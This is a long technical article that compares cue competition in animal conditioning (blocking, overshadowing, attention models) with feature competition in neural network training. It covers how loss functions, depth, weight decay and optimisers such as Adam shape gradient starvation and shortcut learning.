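The Rescorla-Wagner equation is consistent with the result if the mice's responding reached its ceiling before the light's associative strength did. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy can reach 100% while its cross-entropy loss is still falling. Blocking in a network should therefore continue to grow after accuracy has levelled off, so a developer who stops the first phase at full accuracy may underestimate it.

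### Learning from a smaller outcome

Psychologists call the recovery of learning about an added cue "unblocking". Kamin produced it by strengthening the shock, as the equation predicts. In 1976, Anthony Dickinson, Geoffrey Hall and Nicholas Mackintosh produced it by taking a shock away. Their rats first learned that a cue signaled two shocks, one shortly after the other. The researchers then added another cue and omitted the second shock. These rats learned to fear the added cue more than rats whose shocks had not changed.

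The equation instead predicts that the added cue should signal safety. If the first cue has a strength of 1 and λ falls to 0.5, the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the added cue's strength falls from 0 to −0.15. Gradient descent on squared error makes the same prediction, because a smaller target gives the new feature a negative weight.

Unblocking can also occur when the animal's own reward stays the same. In *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats*, rats that already expected a food pellet learned about a new cue when it signaled that a rat behind a transparent barrier would also be fed. The equation can explain this only if λ includes the value of the other rat's food.

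A change in the outcome's content has a clearer counterpart in neural networks. A language model's target consists of many tokens, and an error on any of them can train a new feature even if the model already predicts the rest.

### Familiar cues are harder to learn about

If a rat hears a tone many times with no consequence, it later learns more slowly that the tone predicts a shock. This is called latent inhibition. In the Rescorla-Wagner equation, the tone's strength starts at 0 and λ is also 0, so the error is 0 and the early exposures should have no effect.

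In experiments that Sanderson and colleagues cite, latent inhibition was also specific to the setting where the exposures took place, so the animals had not simply become worse at hearing the tone.

A linear network would not show latent inhibition, because a feature that has had no relation to the target starts fine-tuning with a weight of zero, and that weight then changes at the normal rate. A network with several layers might show a similar effect if pretraining on other tasks weakened its internal representation of the feature. Pretraining could also strengthen that representation, which would make familiar features easier to learn about.

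### Two models in which attention changes

Latent inhibition suggests that the salience of a cue changes with experience. In 1975 Mackintosh proposed a model in which α is the attention an animal pays to a cue, and John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed another in 1980. The two models differ in what makes attention rise or fall.

#### Mackintosh: attention to the better predictor

In Mackintosh's model, each cue has its own error:

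ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ)

The cues therefore do not compete for a shared error. They compete for attention, which changes after each trial:

- αᵢ rises if |λ − Vᵢ| < |λ − V_rest|
- αᵢ falls if |λ − Vᵢ| ≥ |λ − V_rest|

V_rest is the combined strength of all the other cues present, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters. Attention to a cue rises if that cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues combined.

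Suppose a noise has reached a strength of 0.942 after eight trials, as in the earlier example, and a light is then added. The light starts with a strength of 0 and an attention of 0.3, and β is 1. On the first compound trial, the light's own error is 1, so its strength rises by 0.3. But the noise was the better predictor, so attention to the light falls. The model does not specify by how much, but if attention falls to 0.1, the light gains only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 on the second trial.

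#### Pearce and Hall: attention after surprise

In the Pearce-Hall model, the amount learned depends on the outcome and on attention:

ΔVᵢ = Sᵢαᵢλ

αᵢ on the next trial = |λ − ΣV| on this trial

Sᵢ is the cue's fixed salience. Surprise on a trial sets how much attention the animal will pay to the cue next time, but has no effect on learning during that trial.

If the light has a salience of 0.3 and attention to it starts at 1 because it is new, it gains 0.3 on the first compound trial. The noise had already predicted 0.942 of the outcome, so attention to the light then drops to 0.058, and the light gains only 0.3 × 0.058 = 0.017 on the second trial.

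#### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the light's gains in a blocked animal with those in a control animal not previously trained with the noise. For Mackintosh's model, attention is assumed to stay at 0.3 in the control animal, for which the two cues predict the outcome equally well.

| Model | First compound trial, blocked | First compound trial, control | Second trial, blocked | Second trial, control |
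|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | 0.017 | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| Mackintosh | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Pearce-Hall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.3 |

All three models produce blocking, but only the Rescorla-Wagner equation produces it on the first compound trial. On that trial, Kamin's rats seemed to learn all they ever would about the light, which fits the two attention models. But in 1982 Balaz, Kasprow and Miller reported blocking after a single compound trial, which neither attention model can explain.

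The attention models disagree about how attention to a cue changes once it reliably predicts an outcome. Attention rises in Mackintosh's model but falls in the Pearce-Hall model because the outcome is no longer surprising. In 1979, Hall and Pearce trained rats with a tone followed by a weak shock, then made the shock stronger. These rats learned about the stronger shock more slowly than rats for which the tone was new. This supports the Pearce-Hall model, but in other experiments animals and people have learned faster about cues that had been good predictors, which is consistent with Mackintosh's model. Some later models include both kinds of attention.

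Both models explain latent inhibition. A tone with no consequences doesn't predict any outcome better than its surroundings do, so Mackintosh's rule reduces attention to it. In the Pearce-Hall model, attention falls to |0 − 0| = 0 because no shock is expected and none occurs. The Pearce-Hall model can also explain unblocking when a shock is omitted, because an unexpected omission is as surprising as an unexpected shock. Attention to the added cue stays high, so the animal can learn that the remaining shock follows it.

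Plain gradient descent has no counterpart to Mackintosh's rule or the Pearce-Hall rule. A multilayer network can learn faster about a feature that already affects its output than about one that does not, which somewhat resembles Mackintosh's rule. A developer could imitate the Pearce-Hall rule by raising the learning rate after unexpectedly large errors.

### Some cues suit some outcomes

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water and set off a light and a click whenever a rat licked the spout. Some rats then received shocks, and others received radiation or a drug that made them ill. In a later test, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but drank water accompanied by the light and click. The shocked rats did the opposite.

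A flavour overshadows a light when the outcome is illness, but the light overshadows the flavour when the outcome is shock. The Rescorla-Wagner equation cannot produce this reversal with one salience (α) for each cue and one learning rate (β) for each outcome. The result with illness means the flavour's α must be larger. Replacing illness with shock changes β for both cues equally, so the flavour should still overshadow the light. To produce the reversal, the equation needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and outcome.

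Pretrained networks may well behave similarly. A language model's existing weights may connect a question's topic strongly to the content of the answer but only weakly to its length. The topic would then be the more salient feature for content but not for length, so a developer would need to measure salience separately for each target.

### When one cue helps another

A rat that smells a faint odour and later becomes ill often learns little about the odour. In 1979, Rusiniak, Hankins, Garcia and Brett found that rats learned a much stronger aversion to the odour when it came with a distinctive taste. This effect, the reverse of overshadowing, is called potentiation. According to one explanation, the odour reminds the rat of the taste, which the rat has learned to associate with illness.

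Potentiation has also appeared in experiments that use the blocking design. In 2000, Batson and Batsell reported that training with one flavour cue increased later learning about a second cue added to it.

One sound can also strengthen learning about another if there is a long enough gap before the outcome. *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events* (Herrera, Alcalá and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which rats heard a loud tone and a soft clicker together. When a shock followed immediately, the tone overshadowed the clicker. With a gap of 10 seconds there was no overshadowing, and with a gap of 20 seconds the tone strengthened learning about the clicker.

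Herrera and colleagues then tested people with a video game in which coloured lights warned of an attack by a large spaceship. Players could avoid losing points by moving behind a shield. Overshadowing occurred when the attack immediately followed the lights but not when it came after a delay. The group found a similar pattern in navigation tasks, where landmarks competed if they were close to the goal but not if they were far away.

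In a linear network, a companion feature that starts with a weight of zero can only reduce the error available to the other feature, so potentiation should not occur. It could occur in a multilayer network if both features use the same hidden units, because training one feature would then strengthen part of the other's path.

In rats, cues compete less as the delay between cue and outcome grows. Supervised fine-tuning has no such delay, because every example comes with its target. In reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive many steps after the features that predicted it, but the delay does not by itself stop those features from sharing an error, so they can still compete.

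Stahlman and Blaisdell (2009) describe an experiment in which blocking was stronger when both cues had the same timing relative to the outcome. Similarly, two features of a prompt should compete most in a language model when they predict the same part of the response.

### Blocking and reasoning in people

People can arrive at blocking by reasoning. Suppose a patient has a moderate allergic reaction after eating food A, and the same reaction after eating A and B together. If the effects of allergens add up, B is probably harmless, because otherwise it would have made the reaction worse. If they do not add up, or if the reaction to A was already at its maximum, the patient cannot tell whether B is harmless.

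On this account, blocking should be stronger when people believe that effects add up. The Rescorla-Wagner equation has no term for such a belief. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* reports an allergy task of this kind with 200 people. Lower ratings mean stronger blocking. Blocked foods averaged 0.51 when effects added up and 0.59 when they did not, compared with 0.61 for control foods. The first two averages differed in the expected direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136).

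Rats may also be sensitive to whether the effects of two cues add up. Maes and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which blocking was weaker after training that suggested the effects did not add up.

If blocking in people depends on reasoning, it should disappear when they learn without trying to. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, asked people to press a key to identify the colour of a word, a shape or a word inside a shape. Each word or shape appeared in one colour 80% of the time. The instructions did not mention this, but people still came to respond faster when an item appeared in its usual colour.

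In the first experiment, 139 people learned about words alone, shapes alone or both together. The table shows how much faster they responded to the usual colours when tested with words or shapes alone:

| Training | Advantage for words | Advantage for shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Words and shapes together | 36 ms | 37 ms |
| Only the type being tested | 31 ms | 42 ms |

Overshadowing would have made the numbers in the first row clearly smaller than those in the second. Another 1,240 people took part in a blocking experiment, some of whom were told to learn which items went with which colours. Without those instructions, the blocking effect was −2 milliseconds, and the data were 5.9 times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was. With the instructions, the effect was 19 milliseconds.

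Schmidt and De Houwer conclude that people learn about both cues automatically, and that deliberate reasoning then suppresses what they know about the redundant one. The evidence strongly supports their finding that blocking does not occur without instructions. It is less certain that blocking occurs with instructions, because the overall effect in response times was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), although it was significant for words.

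Blocking can also fail when people are trying to learn. Deery and Commins (2025), in *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, asked 60 people to find a hidden target in a virtual pool. One group first learned the target's position from a bright light, and then a green square was added. When tested with only the square visible, this group spent 54% of the time in the correct quarter of the pool, compared with 59% and 46% for two control groups. An earlier study that did find blocking gave people 20 first-phase trials instead of eight, so the first phase in this experiment may have been too short.

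Gradient descent involves no reasoning about causes. If human blocking depends on such reasoning, then finding blocking in people is no reason to expect it in a network during fine-tuning. A closer counterpart to human blocking would be the answers of a language model given a description of the two foods in its prompt. The model can reason about whether allergic effects add up, so telling it that they do could change its answer about food B without changing its weights.

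## How loss function, depth and optimiser change the competition

The derivations so far used a one-layer linear model, squared error and plain gradient descent. Each of these choices affects how features compete. Developers usually give language models many layers and train them with cross-entropy loss and an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the updates to each weight.

### An error that never reaches zero

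Under squared error, learning stops once the output matches the target, but under cross-entropy no output is ever exactly right. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and let its margin, m, be its score for the correct label minus its score for the other one. The error signal that reaches each feature's weight is then one minus the probability of the correct label:

error signal = 1/(1 + e^m)

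The signal is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Suppose two features, A and B, have the same magnitude and predict the label equally well. A network is trained on A alone until A's weight, and therefore the margin, is 5, and then B is added. At first, B's weight grows about 75 times more slowly than it would in an untrained network.

To see how long this lasts, let one unit of time be 1 divided by the learning rate, in steps, so that a learning rate of 0.01 makes one unit 100 steps. After t units, A's weight w satisfies w + e^w = 1 + t, so A reaches 5 after about 150 units. In the second phase A and B gain equally, so B reaches 5 only when A reaches 10 and the margin is 15, which takes about 1.6 million units.

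The table compares B's weight with its weight in a control network that had no training on A alone:

| Time with A and B together | B, blocked | B, control | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.55 | 2.84 | 0.81 |
| 1,500 | 1.53 | 4.00 | 0.62 |
| 15,000 | 2.66 | 5.15 | 0.48 |
| 1,500,000 | 4.96 | 7.46 | 0.34 |

Under squared error, the blocking index did not depend on the length of the compound phase. Under cross-entropy, it falls as the phase gets longer, but the phase would have to last more than 10²¹ units to bring it down to 0.1. Cross-entropy therefore only delays learning about B in principle, but no practical training run is long enough to remove the blocking.

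Whether blocking is detected also depends on the measure. After 150 units, when B is presented alone, the blocked network gives the correct label a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.95 in the control. Both networks label every such example correctly, so accuracy would show no blocking.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of this result for linear classifiers trained with losses like cross-entropy on data that some linear classifier can label perfectly. From any starting weights, gradient descent eventually points the weights in the maximum-margin direction, which gives the hardest examples the largest margin for weights of a given length. That direction gives A and B equal weights.

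The starting weights lose their influence extremely slowly. The weights grow like log t, where t is training time, while the part that depends on the starting point usually stays about the same size. In the example, A's lead of 5 over B never shrinks, but it becomes a smaller fraction of the two growing weights. The direction of the weights therefore approaches its limit at a rate of 1/log t, while the loss falls much faster, at 1/t.

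Mice may also continue to learn after their performance has levelled off. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Do Mice Grok?*, reanalysed recordings from four mice that had learned to tell one target odour from many others. During 18 more days of training, the animals' choices barely changed, but the responses of neurons in their olfactory cortex to the two kinds of odour became more distinct. A similar process might explain why Sanderson and colleagues' mice showed blocking by a light after 200 trials but not after 80, although Kumar and colleagues did not study cue competition.

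### Weight decay removes the effect of order, slowly

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, usually (μ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. With this penalty, the loss of a linear model is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point instead of many equally good ones. Training that converges ends there, regardless of any earlier training. For two equal features, the weights at that point are equal, so there is no blocking at convergence.

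The examples change both weights by the same amount, so only the penalty can narrow the gap between them. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty strength of μ = 0.1, the gap shrinks by one part in a million per step and takes about 690,000 steps to halve. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would narrow it by about 0.1%.

Some penalties preserve blocking instead. If the trainer penalises distance from the pretrained weights, the loss still has a single lowest point, but A keeps its full lead there. Weight decay has a similar effect in LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The decay shrinks those matrices, which moves the model back towards its pretrained state.

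Overshadowing still occurs with ordinary weight decay. If one feature has twice the magnitude of another and they always occur together, the weights that minimise the penalised loss divide their contributions 4:1 in favour of the larger feature.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is the loss of training signal for one feature because another already classifies the examples correctly. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They considered a class in which every example contains a common feature and only a fraction also contain a rare one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class. In conditioning terms, trials with the common cue A alone are mixed with trials that present A and the rare cue X together.

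Under these assumptions, if the rare feature appears in 10% of the examples and training stops when the network is 99% confident given the common feature, the network is at most 61% confident given only the rare feature. Training until it is 99.99% confident given the common feature raises that limit to only 72%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. Every training picture still showed the animal's shape. The network labelled all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the originals, which is worse than guessing.

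#### The definition and the theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal definition. They approximate the network's output as a linear function of its weights and record how each weight affects the output on each training example. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, splits this record into separate patterns, which they call features. Each feature j has a strength, sⱼ, and the trained network has a response to it, zⱼ. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2:

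dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this happens under the following conditions:

- The network is very wide, so that the linear approximation holds throughout training.
- The task has two classes, and the loss is cross-entropy with a little weight decay.
- There are two features, and feature 1 is stronger.
- The features are weakly coupled, meaning that each contributes a little to classifying the examples that mainly depend on the other.

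The proof also drops all but the largest terms in the coupling.

In this theory, a single feature can include several cues. If a light and a noise always occur together, the decomposition treats them as one feature, so the theorem cannot describe competition between them. Under squared error, the network learns these features independently, without one starving another, yet a light and a noise still overshadow each other. Cross-entropy therefore adds a second kind of competition to the one in the Rescorla-Wagner equation.

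The theorem also concerns the end of training with weight decay, when a linear model's weights do not depend on the order of training. It is therefore closer to overshadowing than to blocking, and specifically to the finding that a stronger cue overshadows more.

#### Two crescents

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just separated the classes. This time the network used only horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points.

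The vertical position was as informative as before, but the network could now reduce the loss without it. Longer training, weight decay, Adam and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not restore the curved boundary.

#### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's output:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × output²

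Training can lower the ordinary loss on an example by making the network more confident in a feature it already uses or by teaching it a new one. The penalty raises the loss as confidence grows. In the linear approximation, it also cancels the terms that link one example's remaining error to another's, so a strong feature no longer hinders the learning of a weak one.

The table shows accuracy on tests where the usual shortcut fails:

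| Task | Test | Cross-entropy alone | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | Slightly altered to mislead the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred kinds | Slightly altered to mislead the network | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits | Link between colour and label reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Group with the lowest accuracy | 40.4% | 83.2% |

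On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy hardly changed, at 92.8% and 92.9%. In the hair-colour task average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

The results on coloured digits suggest how the method works. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. But the ordinary network's predictions had near-total confidence, while the other network's had much less. In the second network, a digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when a digit was present.

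These figures probably overstate what a developer could expect without knowing the shortcut, because the researchers used the test conditions to choose settings for the coloured digits and tuned four settings to improve the worst group in the hair-colour task.

Spectral decoupling would not prevent the blocking of a perfectly redundant feature, at least in the linear example. With λ = 0.01, the penalty balances the error signal at a margin of about 3.4, which acts as a finite target. If A alone has reached that margin, B gains no weight, as under squared error. If A starts at 5, the total exceeds the target, and training lowers both weights equally until A is at about 4.2 and B at about −0.8. The method can help when the dominant feature fails on some training examples, as colour does here, because fitting those examples still requires another feature.

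### Depth turns a head start into a monopoly

In a one-layer model, a feature's rate of learning does not depend on how much the network already uses it. In a deeper network it does. Suppose each feature reaches the output through its own path of two weights, a and b, so that its strength V is a × b. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If a and b start equal, then:

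rate of change of V = 2 × learning rate × V × error

Strength now grows in proportion to itself, so a weak path grows slowly and a strong one quickly.

Let two features start with strengths of 0.001 and learn at rates in a ratio of 2:1. They share a target of 1 under squared error. Whenever the slower feature's strength has multiplied by some factor, the faster one's has multiplied by the square of that factor. By the time the two strengths add up to 1, the slower path has grown about 31-fold and the faster one about 969-fold:

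| Layers | Faster feature | Slower feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

Smaller starting strengths make the split more uneven. If both features in the two-layer network start at 0.1, they end with shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If they start at one millionth, the slower feature ends with about 0.001.

Depth strengthens blocking as well. In the earlier squared-error example, A had a strength of 0.942 when B appeared, and the blocking index was 0.942. If B's path in a two-layer network starts at 0.001, B ends at 0.00106, whereas it reaches 0.5 in a control network where both features start at 0.001. This raises the blocking index to 0.998.

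These calculations use a simple case of a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear steps. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that such networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) restates the equation for L layers, in which growth is proportional to V^(2 − 2/L). This factor is 1 for one layer and V for two.

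In those standard solutions every feature has its own target, so a slow feature eventually catches up. When two features share a target, the faster one can eliminate the error while the slower one is still on its plateau, and the slower one then never catches up.

Depth also makes a feature's magnitude contribute less to its salience. In the analysis by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, doubling a feature's magnitude gives it a 4:1 advantage in learning rate in a one-layer network but only 2:1 in a two-layer network. Even so, when starting strengths are small, the two-layer network ends with more unequal shares (0.97 and 0.03) than the one-layer network (0.8 and 0.2).

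### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, v. Its step is:

step = learning rate × average gradient/(√v + ε)

If the gradient is steady, the ratio is close to 1, whether the gradient is 0.5 or 0.0067. The small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, prevents division by zero.

In the cross-entropy example, B would therefore learn at full speed despite its weak signal. After any number of steps, its weight would be almost the same as in the control network, and the blocking index would be near zero.

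But Adam still gives A and B equal gains. If training instead stops at a fixed loss, such as the loss at a margin of 10, B reaches 2.5 in the blocked network and 5 in the control, so the index is 0.5 with either Adam or plain gradient descent. Under squared error Adam doesn't help either, because earlier training on A leaves too little error to divide between A and B. Any comparison of optimisers therefore has to specify when training stops.

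Old gradients and noise can delay or prevent the rescaling. If v still reflects gradients of 0.5 when the signal drops to 0.0067, their influence takes about 8,600 steps to fade at the usual settings. Fine-tuning with fresh averages avoids this delay. Noise is a more lasting obstacle because v also includes the variation between batches. If a gradient averages 0.0067 but typically varies by 0.1, Adam divides by about 0.1, and the network again learns B slowly.

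#### What Adam does to overshadowing

Adam should also make overshadowing milder. If it moves both weights equally, features with magnitudes of 2 and 1 contribute to the output in a ratio of 2:1 instead of 4:1.

This agrees with *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), which proves that Adam approaches a different maximum-margin solution, one that limits the largest weight instead of the overall length of the weight vector. The proof assumes that each training step uses all the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that with one example per step, Adam can instead reach the same solution as gradient descent on some datasets.

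Adam's constant ε matters only very late in training. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient once gradients are much smaller than ε, but that the solution takes far longer to change. In the example with A and B, the signal falls to 10⁻⁸ only when the margin reaches about 18.

#### Experiments with competing features

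Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches. In one task, both the handwritten digit and a coloured patch in the corner of each image identified the class. When they swapped the patch colours at test, the network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and the one trained with Adam scored 86%.

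In another task, each image had a simple digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit matched the label 95% of the time, and the vehicle always did. With the digit blacked out, accuracy in the worst group was 1.7% after training with SGD and 20.6% after training with Adam. Adam also did better than SGD in the worst group on four standard image and text datasets.

Adam does not always favour the feature that developers want, and it did not help with the two crescents. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits, each with one lit pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. They compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of the update across the main directions of each weight matrix.

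SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer, while Muon began to use the pixel earlier. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon on digits without the pixel, and could also outperform Adam. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Both sets of results fit the idea that rescaling helps the weaker feature, which is the pixel when it is faint and the shape when the pixel is bright.

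Batch size can also change the result. Jacobs and Burkholz show mathematically that noise from small batches makes Muon's average update nearly proportional to the gradient, so strong features again grow faster than weak ones. In their experiments, smaller batches also produced simpler internal representations in vision and language models.

These comparisons are evidence about overshadowing, because the competing features are present together from the start. They do not test the prediction that Adam weakens blocking, because that would require training the network on one feature before adding the other.

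### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

Depth matters less if pretraining has already built part of a feature's path. Suppose the first weight on each path of the two-layer network starts at 1 and the second at 0, so that the network represents both features strongly but uses neither for the new task. With learning rates of 2:1, the final shares are 0.70 and 0.30, which is close to the one-layer result and far from the earlier two-layer result of 0.97 and 0.03. Fine-tuning may therefore follow the simple rule more closely for features the model already represents than for features it has to build.

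The general form of this idea is to approximate the fine-tuned model as linear in the change to its weights:

new output ≈ pretrained output + gradient at the pretrained weights × change in weights

A pretrained model's output can supply the prediction that blocks new learning. Two features compete to the extent that their gradients overlap, because a training step that changes the model's response to one also changes its response to the other. A developer can measure this overlap before fine-tuning and calculate how a training step on a prompt with both features would change the response to each feature alone.

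Evidence that real language models stay in this regime is mixed. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support the approximation for pretrained language models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) notes that earlier work found such behaviour only under certain conditions on the prompt and the scale of training, but it also reports supporting measurements of its own on LLaMA-3-8B.

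According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning is not always linear, but penalising distance from the pretrained model can keep it linear. The same kind of penalty preserves A's lead over B, so blocking should last in the setting where the simple rule is most accurate.

A developer can check the approximation by measuring the gradient overlaps again after fine-tuning. If they have barely changed, the one-layer calculations are a reasonable guide, except that with cross-entropy a blocked feature recovers slowly instead of staying blocked permanently. If they have changed a lot, the network has rebuilt its features during training, and the deeper model, with its self-reinforcing growth, describes the competition better.

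## What makes one feature overshadow another in a network

The calculations so far assumed that one feature had a larger magnitude or a faster learning rate than another. In a trained network, an experimenter must first show that competition reduced learning about one feature, then find out what gave the other its advantage.

Feature Y overshadows feature X if a network trained on both relies on X less than an identical network trained on X alone. For a fair comparison, both networks must see X equally often, with the same targets and for the same number of updates. Reliance on X is how far X by itself moves the output towards the target, measured on inputs where Y is absent or random.

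The table shows four possible results, with made-up numbers, for a task with two classes. Guessing scores 50%, and Y alone would score 95%.

| Result | X after joint training | X after training alone | Y after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y overshadows X | 55% | 95% | 95% |
| Preference for Y, no overshadowing | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| X is too hard to learn | 52% | 52% | 95% |
| Each overshadows the other | 75% | 95% | 75% |

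In the last row, neither feature dominates, yet each has suppressed the other. The Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts this for two equally salient cues, which end at 0.5 each. But Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, cite evidence that in animals, cues of low salience overshadow each other but cues of high salience do not.

Machine learning researchers often study "shortcuts", features that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. The paper measures a network's preference between two features as half the difference between the network's scores for them, so this measure would be zero in the last row of the table.

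### Measuring salience separately

Salience can explain overshadowing only if researchers can measure it in some other way. Otherwise, "the more salient feature won" just restates the result.

Sosa and Treviño review several measures used with animals. One is how strongly untrained rats react when a light comes on, by rearing up or touching the bulb. Another is how quickly animals learn about a cue presented alone. Training can change how much attention a cue attracts, so the response after a single pairing is in principle a purer measure, but one trial gives little statistical power. This is less of a problem with networks, because an experimenter can repeat the single update from the same starting weights with many different examples.

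*Category relevance attenuates overshadowing in human predictive learning* (Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay, 2023) used a design that would also suit networks. Each person learned about some colours alone, some Chinese characters alone and some colour-character pairs, so the researchers could compare colours trained in pairs with colours trained alone, and likewise for characters. In a second experiment, people first solved problems in which only one category mattered. That category was then less prone to overshadowing, so salience depends partly on what the learner has found useful before.

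A separate measure can also show that a prediction is wrong. Alcalá and colleagues describe an allergy task in which people gave higher ratings to striking foods, such as snake, than to cucumber when each was trained alone. The experimenters expected less blocking with the striking foods but found more.

### Input magnitude

In a one-layer linear model, a feature with twice the magnitude of another contributes four fifths of the output if the two always occur together. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested the effect of magnitude using features that sometimes indicate different labels. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

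In one experiment, each example combined two numbers, one for each feature, spread across 100 inputs. The "core" feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was no more predictive but had a larger magnitude. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the magnitude, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias grew with network depth but was very small in linear networks.

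The linear result is consistent with the four-fifths calculation because the two cover different cases. When features always occur together, there are many equally good ways to divide the weight between them. If they sometimes disagree, a linear model has a single best solution. Making a feature 64 times larger reduces its weight in that solution to 1/64 of what it was, so its contribution stays the same and magnitude affects only how quickly training reaches the solution.

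Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for wide networks with one layer of nonlinear units. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's magnitude and *μ* measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to *μ* = 1.28 and one of 85% to *μ* = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the 85% feature once its magnitude is more than 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. The derivation uses several approximations, so it is a better guide to which feature overshadows the other than to the size of the effect.

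In images, the size of a shape plays the role of magnitude. The same researchers drew a circle and a square in each picture and let the colour of each shape predict the label. An image classifier relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one was somewhat more predictive.

They also trained classifiers on photographs of birds against different backgrounds. The classifiers were more sensitive to the background than its predictivity justified, so the researchers concluded that the background must be more available. This reasoning is circular, because it infers availability from the result that availability is supposed to explain. But when they shrank the background or removed its colour, the classifiers did better on birds in misleading settings, which independently supports their conclusion.

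None of these comparisons meets the strict definition of overshadowing, because the baseline is an optimal classifier. A network that could hardly learn the core feature even when trained on that feature alone would also seem biased towards the shortcut.

### Simplicity

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the weaker features alone. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A linear feature needs only one cut, while a five-band feature, in which the classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs four.

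In one dataset, every example had one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, shuffling all 49 five-band features between examples left the networks' predictions unchanged, whereas shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature learned the five-band features and reached 100% accuracy. The presence of the linear feature therefore kept the networks from using the others, which is overshadowing in the strict sense.

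They found the same pattern in 50,000 pictures that showed either a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four kinds of image classifier used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone. Overshadowing is not always this complete. Vasudeva and colleagues later found that networks trained with Adam still made some use of the vehicles in similar pictures.

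In a third dataset, the linear feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while many seven-band features always did. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on new examples. Without the linear feature, they learned the seven-band features and scored 100%.

The networks' accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone could have achieved, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. Under the Rescorla-Wagner equation, the errors on those exceptions would have strengthened the seven-band features, but a large network can remove the same errors without learning anything that carries over to new examples.

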